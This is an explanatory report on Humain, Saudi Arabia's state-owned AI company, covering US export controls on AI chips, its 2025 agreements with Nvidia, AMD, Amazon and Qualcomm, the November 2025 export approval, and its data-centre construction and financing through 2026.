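# Humain and Saudi Arabia's bid for large-scale AI computing power

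## The launch of Humain and the agreements of May 2025

Humain is an artificial intelligence company in Riyadh owned by the Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. It builds data centres, rents out computing power and trains AI models that work in Arabic. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched it on 12 May 2025, a day before US President Donald Trump arrived in Riyadh on an official visit. That week Humain announced agreements with the American chip designers Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm and with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The most advanced chips in those agreements could not go to Saudi Arabia without permission from the US government, and the agreements were statements of intent until it first approved exports to Humain in November 2025.

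### AI chips, megawatts and export licences

An AI chip is a processor that carries out a very large number of simple calculations at once. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images on screens. AI companies use them for training, in which a developer adjusts a model's internal numbers by running it over huge amounts of data, and for inference, in which the finished model answers its users. Large models need thousands of chips working together over a fast network, usually in one building. The industry calls the available computing power "compute."

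Companies usually state the size of a data center in megawatts (MW) of electrical power. A count of chips would be misleading because a chip from 2025 does several times the work of one from 2022. Operators also have to arrange power early, since grid connections, transformers and cooling can take years to put in place and limit how many chips can run. A thousand megawatts make a gigawatt (GW), roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. However, a site's megawatt figure describes how much room it has for chips, even if none have been installed.

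The United States controls exports of these chips through the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. BIS's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart* explains the Commerce Control List, which lists the goods, software and technology under the bureau's licensing authority. Whether a listed item needs a licence depends largely on where it is going and who will use it. If it does, the seller applies, and BIS decides under a published policy. A "presumption of approval" means that BIS expects to grant the licence unless it finds a reason not to, and a "presumption of denial" means the reverse. BIS can also attach conditions. Its authority extends to chips made in foreign factories that rely on American technology. Otherwise the controls would miss most of what Nvidia and AMD sell, since their advanced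 chips are made mainly in Taiwan.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sorts destinations into Country Groups, which it lists in *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*. Group A:5 is the most favoured and includes Australia, Canada, France and Germany. Each D group reflects a particular concern. D:1 covers national security, D:4 covers missile technology, and D:5 covers countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A country can be in several groups at once. Saudi Arabia is in D:4 and was already there in the 2011 edition of the table, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* (2011), which also places it in D:3, the group for chemical and biological weapons concerns.

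Saudi Arabia's listing in Country Group D:4 had little bearing on AI chips until 2023. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted advanced AI chips, in October 2022, the new licence requirement was aimed at China and Macau. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023, extended the requirement to every country in D:1, D:4 or D:5 that was not also in one of two favoured groups, A:5 and A:6. *Not Letting the Chips Fall Where They May*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, named Saudi Arabia among the countries newly affected, along with the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Kuwait and some twenty others.

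BIS cited the risk of diversion, the movement of chips to a buyer or country that the licence does not allow. It feared that chips sold to these countries would end up in China or Macau. It was not trying to keep the chips from the Gulf states themselves, and it adopted a presumption of approval for destinations outside D:5, except when the buyer or its parent company had its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. From late 2023, a Saudi company could therefore in principle expect a licence, and the rule set no limit on quantity. A Chinese cloud company that wanted the same chips for a data centre in Riyadh could expect a refusal.

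### The AI Diffusion Rule and its withdrawal

The Biden administration tried to replace this arrangement in January 2025, days before it left office. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule, required a licence for the most capable chips everywhere in the world, with exceptions for allies. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* lists 18 exempt allies and about 120 countries under a cap. Saudi Arabia was among the capped countries.

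BIS expressed the cap in "total processing performance" (TPP), a score that multiplies the number of operations a chip can perform each second by the bit length of the numbers it works on. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, each capped country had a basic allocation of 790 million TPP in total for 2025 to 2027. BIS would presume approval up to that amount and refuse applications beyond it. A government that gave Washington suitable assurances could receive up to twice the basic allocation. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023, scores a little under 16,000, so the basic allocation came to about 50,000 H100s and the doubled one to about 100,000. Newer chips score higher, so a country could have imported fewer of them.

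Before 2028, that route alone would not have let the kingdom buy anything close to the several hundred thousand chips that Nvidia and Humain would announce in May. But the rule also let a single company apply to become a "national validated end user" in a given country, with its own allocation that did not count against the country's. The company's allocation began at 633 million TPP in early 2025 and rose in steps to 5,064 million in 2027, or about 320,000 H100s. The status required an arrangement between the company's government and Washington. The company also had to meet US federal security standards, end its dependence on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese firms, report its chip inventory and customers twice a year, and open its records to American officials.

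American cloud companies could qualify for a separate authorisation, which allowed them to put no more than 7 per cent of their total AI computing power in any one country outside the list of allies. This would have capped what AWS could build in Saudi Arabia under that authorisation. Training one of the most powerful unpublished models there would have needed further authorisation from BIS, whoever owned the data centre. A large Saudi programme was therefore possible under the rule, but it would have been slower, and American officials would have been able to monitor it closely.

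Companies were to comply with the AI diffusion rule from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it was dropping the rule. It argued that the requirements would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status". Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary who heads the bureau, told enforcement officials not to apply the rule. BIS had yet to issue a regulation formalising the withdrawal, and it promised a replacement without giving a date or describing its contents.

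The same announcement contained three pieces of guidance, which the law firm Akin Gump listed in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025). One dealt with China's own advanced chips, including Huawei's Ascend line. Another advised companies on how to stop diversion. In the third, on the use of chips to train AI models, BIS warned of possible consequences for letting Chinese models train or run on American chips. That warning bears directly on a company like Humain, which planned to rent computing power to customers abroad.

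Nvidia and AMD announced their agreements with Humain on the day that BIS withdrew the rule. The withdrawal removed the cap on Saudi Arabia but left the 2023 licence requirement in place. Each large shipment still depended on a decision in Washington, now with no published figure for how much the kingdom might receive.

### The new company

The Saudi Gazette's *Crown Prince launches HUMAIN, new PIF-owned AI company to drive global innovation* (2025) reported the launch on Monday 12 May. Mohammed bin Salman, the kingdom's prime minister and chairman of the PIF, also became chairman of Humain, which the PIF owns. The PIF's representatives linked the launch to the American visit from the start. In an email titled *FYI* (OMalia, 2025), now in the US Justice Department's register of foreign agents' materials, Kelsey OMalia sent the launch release to a recipient who was preparing for Trump's trip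 that week.

Tareq Amin became chief executive. He had led Aramco Digital, the technology subsidiary of the state oil company Saudi Aramco, and before that the Japanese mobile network Rakuten Mobile. Aramco later agreed to take a stake in Humain.

Saudi Arabia already had several bodies working on AI. The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), a government agency founded in 2019, sets national policy on data and AI and had developed ALLaM, a family of large language models for Arabic. The PIF already owned another AI firm, the Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence. In February 2025 the kingdom had also committed $1.5 billion to inference chips from the American start-up Groq, which planned to expand its data centre in Dammam, according to *Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and others strike deals with Saudi Arabia's Humain*. The Saudi Gazette described Humain as a "unified AI entity", which fits a company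 that was meant to combine work the state had until then divided among an agency, a fund and an oil company. Qualcomm (2025) listed ALLaM among Humain's models and credited SDAIA as co-developer.

Humain planned four lines of business, according to the company profile attached to the Nvidia (2025) release: data centres; infrastructure and cloud platforms, through which customers rent the computing power in those data centres; AI models, above all for Arabic; and finished AI products for particular industries. Few companies attempt all four. Data-centre operators normally rent space to cloud companies, which in turn rent chips to model developers. Humain described its Arabic models as "the world's most advanced" of their kind in the profile attached to Nvidia's and AMD's releases, but as "one of" the most advanced in the profile attached to Amazon's, and it cited no test in any of them.

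### The agreements with Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Qualcomm

The companies announced all four agreements in press releases, without disclosing chip prices or what would happen if one side withdrew.

Humain is the paying side in its agreement with Nvidia, which said Humain was "making a major investment" to build data centres in Saudi Arabia but gave no sum. The data centres are projected to have a capacity of up to 500 MW, with several hundred thousand of Nvidia's most advanced GPUs, over five years. Only the first phase has an exact number, a supercomputer with 18,000 GB300s from Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation at the time. The rest of the agreement covers training for thousands of Saudis and Omniverse, Nvidia's software for simulating factories and robots.

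Some press accounts confused the first phase with the full plan. Bridgemena's *HUMAIN and NVIDIA Forge Strategic Partnership to Build AI Factories*, for instance, described the 18,000 chips as powering a 500 MW installation. Nvidia's figures rule that out. If "several hundred thousand" GPUs means 300,000 to 500,000, then 500 MW provides 1 to 1.7 kilowatts for each, and 18,000 would need 18 to 30 MW. The first phase is thus around a twentieth of the plan. Nvidia used definite terms ("will be") for the first phase but described the full 500 MW as "projected", and its statements about the partnership carried the usual legal notice that results may differ materially.

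AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, promised money as well as equipment. According to AMD (2025), "the parties will invest up to $10B" to deploy 500 MW of computing capacity over five years. AMD did not say how it and Humain would divide that sum or how many chips would be deployed. Humain is responsible for the buildings, the power supply and the fibre-optic links between sites, and AMD supplies processors and its ROCm software, which developers use to run AI programs on AMD chips. The sites were to stretch "from the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia to the United States", so part of the 500 MW might be built outside Saudi Arabia.

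The commitment is also less firm than the headline suggests. AMD wrote of 500 MW without qualification in the body of the release, but gave the figure as "up to 500 megawatts" in the legal notice below it. The notice also lists export regulations and licensing requirements among the risks. AMD said that the first deployments were already under way and that the partners were on track for "multi-exaflop capacity by early 2026". An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second, a rate that only a few hundred of AMD's chips could reach in the low-precision arithmetic common in AI.

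Middle East AI News' *Saudi forms AI-focused $10B joint venture with AMD* reported a more demanding first step of 50 MW by the last quarter of 2025 and named the network equipment maker Cisco as a third participant. In November 2025, AMD (2025) announced that the three companies would invest in a joint venture to deploy up to 1 GW by 2030, double the earlier target. The first phase would be 100 MW, with operations now due to start in 2026.

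**Amazon Web Services.** AWS and Humain announced plans to invest more than $5 billion in an "AI Zone" in Saudi Arabia, an area with dedicated AWS servers, networks and AI services. Amazon's *AWS and HUMAIN announce groundbreaking AI Zone to accelerate AI adoption* describes the investment as joint, again without giving each company's share. It gives no megawatt or chip figures and no end date. The $5 billion can't be used to estimate the computing power, because it also covers AWS services and staff training.

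Amazon described the $5 billion AI Zone as additional to the $5.3 billion it was already spending on an AWS "region", a cluster of ordinary cloud data centres due to open in Saudi Arabia in 2026. Humain planned to build products for its own customers on AWS technology and to work with AWS on a marketplace where Saudi government bodies could find and manage AI software. Amazon's most firmly worded pledge was a commitment with the PIF to train 100,000 Saudi citizens in cloud computing and generative AI. Six months later, Amazon still called the AI Zone "planned" and the $5 billion a "joint plan" in *AWS and HUMAIN expand partnership with NVIDIA AI infrastructure* (2025).

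**Qualcomm**, best known for its mobile phone processors, signed the loosest of the four agreements, a memorandum of understanding with Humain "with the intent to enter a strategic collaboration". The two companies hoped to develop data centres that use Qualcomm's processors for inference, and to run ALLaM on phones and other devices with Qualcomm chips. Qualcomm also said it would set up a chip design centre with the Saudi communications ministry. The company named no sum, quantity or date.

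### The target for 2030

Humain's stated goal was 1.9 GW of data-centre capacity by 2030, a figure Bridgemena reported alongside the Nvidia agreement. Of the May agreements, only those with Nvidia and AMD gave a capacity that can be compared with this goal. Each would supply 500 MW if carried out in full, for a total of 1,000 MW, or about 53 per cent of the goal. Both run for five years from May 2025, so they would end in the target year, with no allowance for delay.

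That 53 per cent is an upper bound, because both totals are stated as "up to" figures and any AMD site in the United States would reduce the share inside the kingdom. Humain had announced no supplier of comparable size for the remaining 900 MW. The AI Zone might provide part of it, but Amazon did not state the zone's capacity. Nvidia's first 18,000 chips, the only batch with an exact number, would take up between 1 and 2 per cent of the target, and in May 2025 Humain did not yet have an American licence for them.

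## The first US export approvals, June to November 2025

Humain received its first American export approval six months after its launch. According to Axios' *Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home* (2025), a Commerce Department official said during Trump's Gulf tour that the Bureau of Industry and Security had issued new guidance to keep American adversaries from getting AI chips through workarounds.

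### Why the licences took six months

By July the department had approved no chips for either Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Middle East Eye's *US officials do not want to sell advanced AI chips*. Press reports on the argument inside the government mostly concerned the Emirates. Some officials feared that China would gain access to the technology there and wanted new terms for a deal to send the country up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year. A fifth of those would go to G42, a state-owned Emirati AI company, and the Wall Street Journal reported that the department did not plan to approve any for it. Humain was likewise a state-owned Gulf company that wanted to buy chips in its own name. Supporters of the sales argued that the United States could lose the Gulf market to China if it refused. Huawei had already approached both countries about AI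 chips.

Saudi Arabia's ties to China also caused concern. Kahn (2025), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang earnings call namechecked Saudi AI company Humain*, reported that some national security experts had doubts about Humain because the kingdom has defence technology transfer agreements with China. Several Saudi companies had also spoken openly about using Chinese AI models, including Aramco, which uses DeepSeek's models and agreed in October 2025 on outline terms for a minority stake in Humain. This evidence concerns Humain's owners and home country, and Kahn reported no case of Humain passing chips to anyone.

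Some of the delay probably had little to do with the Gulf. Current and former officials told The Wire China, for *Walling Off China* (2025), that export controls had become a lower priority than trade negotiations. Licence approvals had almost stopped, and tens of thousands of applications were pending. *Firmer Details Emerge on U.S.-Gulf AI Cooperation*, an analysis by Robert Mogielnicki for AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf, mentions China's role in the region and bureaucratic resistance among the explanations for the slow progress. People outside the government cannot tell how much each factor contributed.

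Humain may also have been slow to start the US approval process. In late August its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said that Saudi regulators had cleared the purchase of 18,000 Nvidia chips. He called the American steps "formalities that we are going to start going through very, very soon", according to Capacity's *How Humain plans to use US chips* (2025). By the end of October Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Groq had applied for licences to sell to the kingdom, according to MEXC's *Humain plans not to use Huawei chips to gain U.S. approval*, a repost on a cryptocurrency exchange's website that draws on an interview with Amin.

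American companies operating in the Gulf got their licences first. In October BIS approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia exports for projects in the Emirates, but the buyers were American customers such as Oracle, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025). G42 was still negotiating with the Commerce Department, and said in Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* that it had the protocols to house and own such chips safely. Microsoft obtained a licence for the Emirates in early November, according to Newsio's *U.S. greenlights AI chip exports to Gulf tech giants* (2025), again with no mention of G42. Washington was therefore willing to let advanced chips into the region but still hesitated to approve sales to companies owned by Gulf governments.

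### What Humain offered

In late October, Amin tried to answer these doubts publicly at the Future Investment Initiative, Riyadh's annual investment conference. Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025) reports that he was confident Washington would clear the chips because Humain had given American officials detailed guarantees, including a promise not to buy equipment from Huawei. "In our case, I will never do that," Amin said. He had earlier been a vice-president in Huawei's carrier business, according to his biography in Webex's *Momentum & AI*.

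The vow went further than American law clearly required. In May the Commerce Department had warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips could violate US export controls. Fortune (2025) reported that the department then softened the warning to a notice about the risks and removed a reference to using the chips "anywhere in the world". Humain was giving up a supplier that had been seeking business in the kingdom, and with it some bargaining power with the Americans.

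A promise not to buy from Huawei would not stop a Chinese company from renting Humain's Nvidia processors over a network. Amin said he had also shown American officials a "defense package" describing Humain's security arrangements, but MEXC's report does not give the package's contents. He expected an answer in November, when Mohammed bin Salman was due in Washington.

### The three government acts of 18 and 19 November

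The crown prince's visit was his first to the United States since 2018. Over two days the governments announced an AI memorandum of understanding, a Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership and an export approval for Humain, the only one of the three announcements that included a number.

In its *Fact Sheet* of 18 November, the White House described the memorandum in one substantive sentence, writing that the kingdom would be able to use leading American systems and that the memorandum would protect American technology from "foreign influence". The fact sheet does not state how many chips the kingdom would receive, when it would receive them or how the technology would be protected.

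The two foreign ministers, Prince Faisal bin Farhan and Marco Rubio, signed the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership. Their *Joint Statement* (2025) lists the supply of advanced semiconductors, the building of AI infrastructure, the development of applications and skills, and investment between the two countries. It too gives no amounts, dates or security terms. But the ministers endorsed the commercial idea behind Humain by describing clusters in Saudi Arabia that would serve "local, regional, and global demand" for computing.

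It is unclear whether the memorandum and the partnership are separate documents. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia and US sign ‘Strategic Artificial Intelligence Partnership’* (2025) dates the ministers' signing to Wednesday 19 November, and Mogielnicki also treats it as a second step after the memorandum, but Zawya's *Strategic AI partnership to leverage US tech ecosystem* dates it to Tuesday 18 November, the day of the memorandum. Zawya's *Saudi Arabia and US seal major AI and civil nuclear agreements* lists an AI "strategic partnership" among Tuesday's agreements, where the White House lists a memorandum. The two governments may have used different names for the same text.

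The unpublished terms could matter more than the names. On 19 November, people familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that under the accord Washington would "look favorably upon a negotiated volume" of AI chips (*US Plans to Approve Sale of Chips to Saudi AI Venture Humain*, 2025). AGSI also raised the possibility that the governments had privately agreed on a longer schedule of exports, or that Washington had kept the first allotment small to preserve its leverage. Ten months later the exact details were still secret (Martin, *Saudi AI firm HUMAIN to launch giant global VC fund this year*, 2026). Amin told Martin that the agreement gives Humain access to all the semiconductors it needs. That would fit a larger volume agreed in private, but Amin was raising money at the time and had good reason to sound certain.

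The Commerce Department gave the approval that allowed chips to move. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorised G42 and Humain to receive the "equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)". Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) makes clear that each company has its own allowance of that size. The allowance is measured in computing power, so Humain could in principle fill it with a larger number of weaker chips. The approval doesn't oblige anyone to buy or sell. Humain used it quickly. Arabian Business reported that Amin announced the arrival of a first Nvidia shipment in December.

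### Which conditions are public

The department made the approval conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which it did not list. It said BIS would monitor compliance continuously and was "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements", which suggests that some details were still under discussion on the day of the announcement. Amin nevertheless wrote on LinkedIn that Humain had received "the full export control approvals" for Nvidia's latest chips, as quoted in Middle East AI News' *US approves up to 70,000 advanced AI chips for G42, HUMAIN*. G42 did name a compliance framework that would govern its chips, the Regulated Technology Environment.

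Amin disclosed one restriction in September 2026, Martin reported. Humain will not let anyone use its computing power to train Chinese frontier models, the most capable ones. It may still run Chinese open-source models for customers in its Saudi data centres, because the restriction applies to training and Amin regards this service as inference only. Amin attributed these terms to the framework with the US government, so they may belong to the bilateral agreement, the export licence or both. The status of the Huawei vow is similarly unclear, because Amin called it a guarantee but the Commerce Department's statement does not mention it.

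Humain must meet security standards and report to BIS, but the department has not published what the standards are, how often Humain must report, how it must check its customers, or what would happen after a breach. The withdrawn AI Diffusion Rule, by contrast, had set out its reporting duties in public.

### The commercial plans of the same week

On 19 November, at the U.S.-Saudi Investment Forum in Washington, Humain and its partners announced plans far larger than the approval covered, and gave sizes for four of them.

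| Partner | Announced size | Location | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Up to 600,000 chips over three years | Saudi Arabia and the United States | Nvidia, including GB300s |
| xAI | A main site of 500 MW or more | Saudi Arabia | Nvidia |
| Amazon | Up to 150,000 AI chips | Riyadh | Nvidia and Amazon's Trainium |
| AMD and Cisco | Up to 1 GW by 2030 | Saudi Arabia | AMD |

The Nvidia figure of 600,000 is the broadest. HUMAIN (2025) presented it as an expansion of the May agreement. The new plan shortened the period from five years to three and added data centres in the United States, where Humain would work with the American company Global AI. Humain did not say how the 600,000 would be split between Saudi Arabia and the United States. Three weeks earlier, Amin had spoken of 400,000 chips by 2030.

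Elon Musk's company xAI, which develops the Grok models, signed a framework agreement to build and run data centres with Humain and to introduce Grok across Saudi government and business. HUMAIN (2025) gave neither a price nor an opening date. Uncertainty over Saudi access to American chips had delayed the deal, according to a New York Times report summarised in Capital Brief's *Musk’s xAI to build 500MW data centre in Saudi data with Nvidia*. Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Announces xAI, Humain, Nvidia Partnership To Launch 500MW Project* (2025) reported that the project would start with a 50 MW stage.

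These totals overlap, so adding them would count some chips twice. Humain linked xAI to the launch of a first cluster of about 18,000 GB300s, the same chips that Nvidia had promised in May. The rest of the xAI site will also use Nvidia chips, which are probably part of the 600,000. But the site cannot account for all of them, because Humain's own announcement spreads the 600,000 over two countries and several partners. Newsio's *Elon Musk's xAI will be first customer for Nvidia-backed data center* (2025) instead assigns the full number to the xAI facility.

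Humain described all 150,000 chips in the Amazon agreement as Nvidia GPUs, while Amazon described a mixture of Nvidia GB300s and its own Trainium chips. Amazon's version is more plausible because Amazon designs Trainium and will run the site. The Nvidia chips may well count towards the 600,000, but the Trainium chips cannot, and neither company gave the proportions. Amazon also counts the plan towards the $5 billion announced in May, so the plan adds no new money.

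The joint venture with AMD and Cisco is separate from the Nvidia plans because it uses different chips, starting with AMD's MI450 series. AMD (2025) described it as a deepening of the collaboration that AMD and Humain agreed in May, so its 1 GW most likely includes the earlier 500 MW.

### What 35,000 chips amount to

Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that a gigawatt of computing takes roughly 500,000 chips, or about 2 kW per chip. At that rate, Humain's 35,000 chips would need about 70 MW, and the 600,000 it plans to deploy would need about 1.2 GW. The 35,000 are about 6 per cent of the planned total.

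The approval was enough for the first cluster of 18,000 chips, with almost half the allowance left over. The main xAI site, at 500 MW, would hold about 250,000 chips, seven times as many as Humain had permission to buy.

The number of chips a megawatt can power depends on the chip generation. Nvidia's figures from May, for instance, imply only 1 to 1.7 kilowatts per chip, so the 35,000 chips would need 35 to 60 MW. Newer chips often draw more power, so a gigawatt can run fewer of them, but they also do much more work. Humain would buy its 600,000 chips over three years, and many would probably be faster than the GB300. If so, the approved chips would provide less than 6 per cent of the planned computing power.

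The Nvidia plan and the AMD venture together come to 2.2 GW at 2 kilowatts per chip. Humain had also agreed to use Qualcomm chips for another 200 MW, according to Kahn. The total of 2.4 GW exceeds Humain's 1.9 GW target for 2030, though an undisclosed part of the Nvidia capacity would be in the United States.

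## Construction, money and customers in 2026

By September 2026 Humain was renting out AI chips in Saudi Arabia, but most of its planned capacity was still under construction, out to tender or covered only by a signed agreement. The table shows how far the main projects had got by early November.

| Project | Size | State | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud on Nvidia B300 chips | No figure | Running | Live by early September 2026 |
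| AMD MI355X systems | No figure | Running | Live by 31 August 2026 |
| Oxagon, with DataVolt | 100 MW | Under construction | Late 2027 or 2028 |
| Data centres with Al Moammar | 250 MW | Under construction | 12-month contract signed in 2026 |
| Al-Saad, east Riyadh | 100 MW, option for 200 MW | Tendered | October 2026 (tender) |
| Nvidia expansion | Up to 84 MW | Announced | Late 2026 to August 2027 |
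| AMD and Cisco venture, next phase | Up to 250 MW | Announced | From the second half of 2027 |
| Together AI data centre | 250 MW | Announced | None |
| xAI site | 500 MW or more | Framework agreement | None |

Adding up the rows would overstate the total. Humain announces a building with its developer, the chips with their supplier and the rented share with the customer, so the same megawatts can appear three times. It is especially unclear what the 250 MW figure refers to, because it also appears in a loan framework of January 2026 and as the first stage of a 1 GW joint venture with center3, a subsidiary of the Saudi telecoms group stc.

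### Running systems and building sites

Humain and its partners announced much of this at LEAP, a technology conference in Riyadh that opened on 31 August. That day AMD (2026) said that its MI355X processors, linked by Cisco networking equipment, were serving Humain's customers "in the Kingdom and beyond". TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* (2026) reported the launch of a Humain cloud service on Nvidia's HGX B300 systems, which already ran AI work for Saudi government bodies and companies. The B300 belongs to the same chip family as the GB300 but comes in a different server, so the launch does not prove that the 18,000-chip GB300 supercomputer promised in May 2025 is running.

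AMD gave no megawatt figure for its systems, and TelecomTV reported none for Nvidia's. The November 2025 export approval covered chips that would draw roughly 35 to 70 MW. Unless the US government has licensed more since, the running systems probably draw tens of megawatts in total.

The AMD venture is behind its earlier schedule. In November 2025 the partners planned a first phase of 100 MW, with operations from 2026. AMD's August announcement did not mention that phase. It described a next phase of up to 250 MW on the newer MI400 series, due to start coming online in the second half of 2027. AMD still called the goal of 1 GW by 2030 "on track". Meeting it would mean adding the remaining 750 MW in about three years.

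Oxagon is the industrial city of Neom, the state's development on the Red Sea coast. Humain and the Saudi developer DataVolt have started building 100 MW there, as part of a 360 MW phase on a campus planned for 1.5 GW. Neom's *HUMAIN partners with DataVolt to jointly develop 100MW* (2026) put the opening of the first 100 MW in 2028. Seven weeks later, Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026) reported a phased start from the fourth quarter of 2027. Both schedules fall far short of Neom and DataVolt's original agreement of February 2025, which called for a first phase of 1.5 GW by 2028, according to MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026).

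Humain signed a 12-month contract, estimated at $501 million, with the technology firm Al Moammar Information Systems to design and build data centres in Riyadh. Middle East AI News (2026) linked the contract to 250 MW of capacity. In March, Humain began work on a 24-square-kilometre campus at Al-Saad, in the east of the city, with room for six plots of 1 GW each. It plans to have 1 GW there by 2027.

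That date looks very optimistic. In mid-October, MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) reported that Humain was seeking a contractor for 100 MW at Al-Saad, with an option to expand to 200 MW. The estimated price is $1 billion, or $10 million per megawatt. The Al Moammar contract comes to only $2 million per megawatt, so it probably covers part of the work or part of the 250 MW. Even if both contractors finished everything in 2027, including the optional expansion, Humain would have 450 MW from these contracts.

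All data centres in Saudi Arabia had a combined capacity of 68 MW in 2021 and 467 MW in the first quarter of 2026, according to official data cited in *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026). One gigawatt at Al-Saad by 2027 would add more than twice the 2026 national total in under two years.

### The Nvidia expansion, xAI and Amazon

In October Humain announced an expansion with Nvidia of up to 84 MW, or about 27,000 chips. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026), citing The National, reported that about 6,000 B300 chips would use 14 MW, with deployment starting in the fourth quarter of 2026. Another 21,000 chips from Vera Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, would use 70 MW in 2027. The Rubin part still depended on final agreements, and Humain did not say whether the 84 MW counted towards its earlier targets.

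These figures suggest Humain will need more power per chip than the 2025 estimates implied. The B300 part works out to 2.3 kilowatts per chip and the Rubin part to 3.3 kilowatts. At those rates, the 600,000 Nvidia chips Humain announced in November 2025 would need 1.4 to 2 GW.

The xAI project has made less visible progress. In January 2026, Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN secures $1.2 billion AI infrastructure financing* still described it as a framework agreement for a site of 500 MW or more. The newsletter's September survey of Humain's business listed xAI among the company's partners, but named only DataVolt, center3 and Together AI in connection with new sites. This is weak evidence of the project's status, since a project can advance without a public announcement.

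Amazon's AI Zone with Humain was also still only planned in November 2025, when Amazon (2025) announced that Humain would join a programme that lets it resell AWS services to its own customers. The AWS cloud region is a separate project of Amazon's own, so its opening would not mean that the AI Zone exists. The region is much closer to opening. According to ServerNews' *Саудовскую Аравию превращают в крупный ИИ-хаб* (2026), Amazon announced it in March 2024 and planned to open it in December 2026 with three "availability zones", groups of data centres separate enough that a fault in one should not stop the others.

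### Aramco's stake and the November loans

On 1 November 2026, the PIF and Aramco closed the Humain deal they had outlined a year earlier. Aramco now holds 49 per cent of the company and the PIF 51 per cent, according to the owners' joint statement (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Aramco Acquires 49% Stake in HUMAIN*, 2026). Aramco is to put in about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, along with AI, computing and digital assets (Abdel Azim, *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*, 2026). The owners did not publish a value for those assets, so the cash alone is not enough to work out what they think Humain is worth.

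Those assets may include chips already in operation. When the two sides signed the outline, Middle East AI News' *Aramco to merge AI assets with HUMAIN* listed a data centre with 19,000 Groq inference processors among Aramco's AI holdings. If Aramco has transferred the data centre, Humain has gained running capacity without building it.

A week after the Aramco deal, Humain signed two loan agreements with the National Infrastructure Fund (Infra), a state lender, for up to 2.5 billion riyals ($667 million). Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that the money would pay for chips and power infrastructure. According to Nexithon Technologies' blog post *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), up to $293 million is for chips that would use about 25 MW, and up to $373 million is for substations, transmission lines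 and grid connections that could serve 1 GW.

Nexithon Technologies reads the split as a bet that power connections will become scarcer than chips. It also makes sense to order grid equipment early and chips late simply because substations take years to build, while chips lose value quickly as new generations appear. A power connection would still be useful if American licences were slow or a customer brought its own chips.

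The loans grew out of an agreement that HUMAIN (2026) announced at Davos in January, with non-binding terms for up to $1.2 billion and up to 250 MW of data centres. Humain has since signed loans for a little over half of that sum, but the chip loan covers only a tenth of the capacity.

These deals allow a rough estimate of the full cost. The Al-Saad tender implies about $10 million per megawatt for a building, and the chip loan implies about $12 million per megawatt for chips, if it covers their whole price. Humain now aims for 3 GW by 2030, up from 1.9 GW. At a combined $22 million per megawatt, 3 GW would cost about $66 billion. Humain would pay a smaller share of that if customers installed their own chips.

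### The search for outside money

Humain plans to raise $2.5 billion from private Saudi and foreign investors for a data-centre fund, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Middle East AI News in September. The Riyadh investment bank BSF Capital would manage the fund, which could combine debt and equity. The money would help pay for the 250 MW of capacity that Humain is building with Al Moammar. BSF Capital first needed approval from the Saudi market regulator, which was expected to take two or three months. Humain had not confirmed the fund's size.

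In October 2025 Humain agreed to develop data centres with AirTrunk, a company owned by the American investment firm Blackstone and a Canadian pension fund. Bloomberg's *Blackstone, Riyadh’s Humain Ink $3 Billion Data Center Deal* (2025) put the initial investment at about $3 billion.

Amin also wants to list Humain's shares in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029, and by September 2026 he was assembling a team to prepare. Kurt Davis Jr of the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock that the PIF has said explicitly that it wants its companies to rely less on state money. Hancock reported this in the context of a wider tightening of Saudi public spending. Construction costs help explain the pressure, since Alvarez & Marsal estimates that building about half of the kingdom's announced data-centre capacity by 2030 would take up to $42 billion, including $32 billion of debt.

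Davis argued that a listing would give Humain permanent capital and audited accounts, which would make its debt cheaper. He also saw a problem with the 2029 date, because Humain would be asking the public to invest during construction, with most of the spending still to come. Foreign investors might also help Humain keep its access to American chips.

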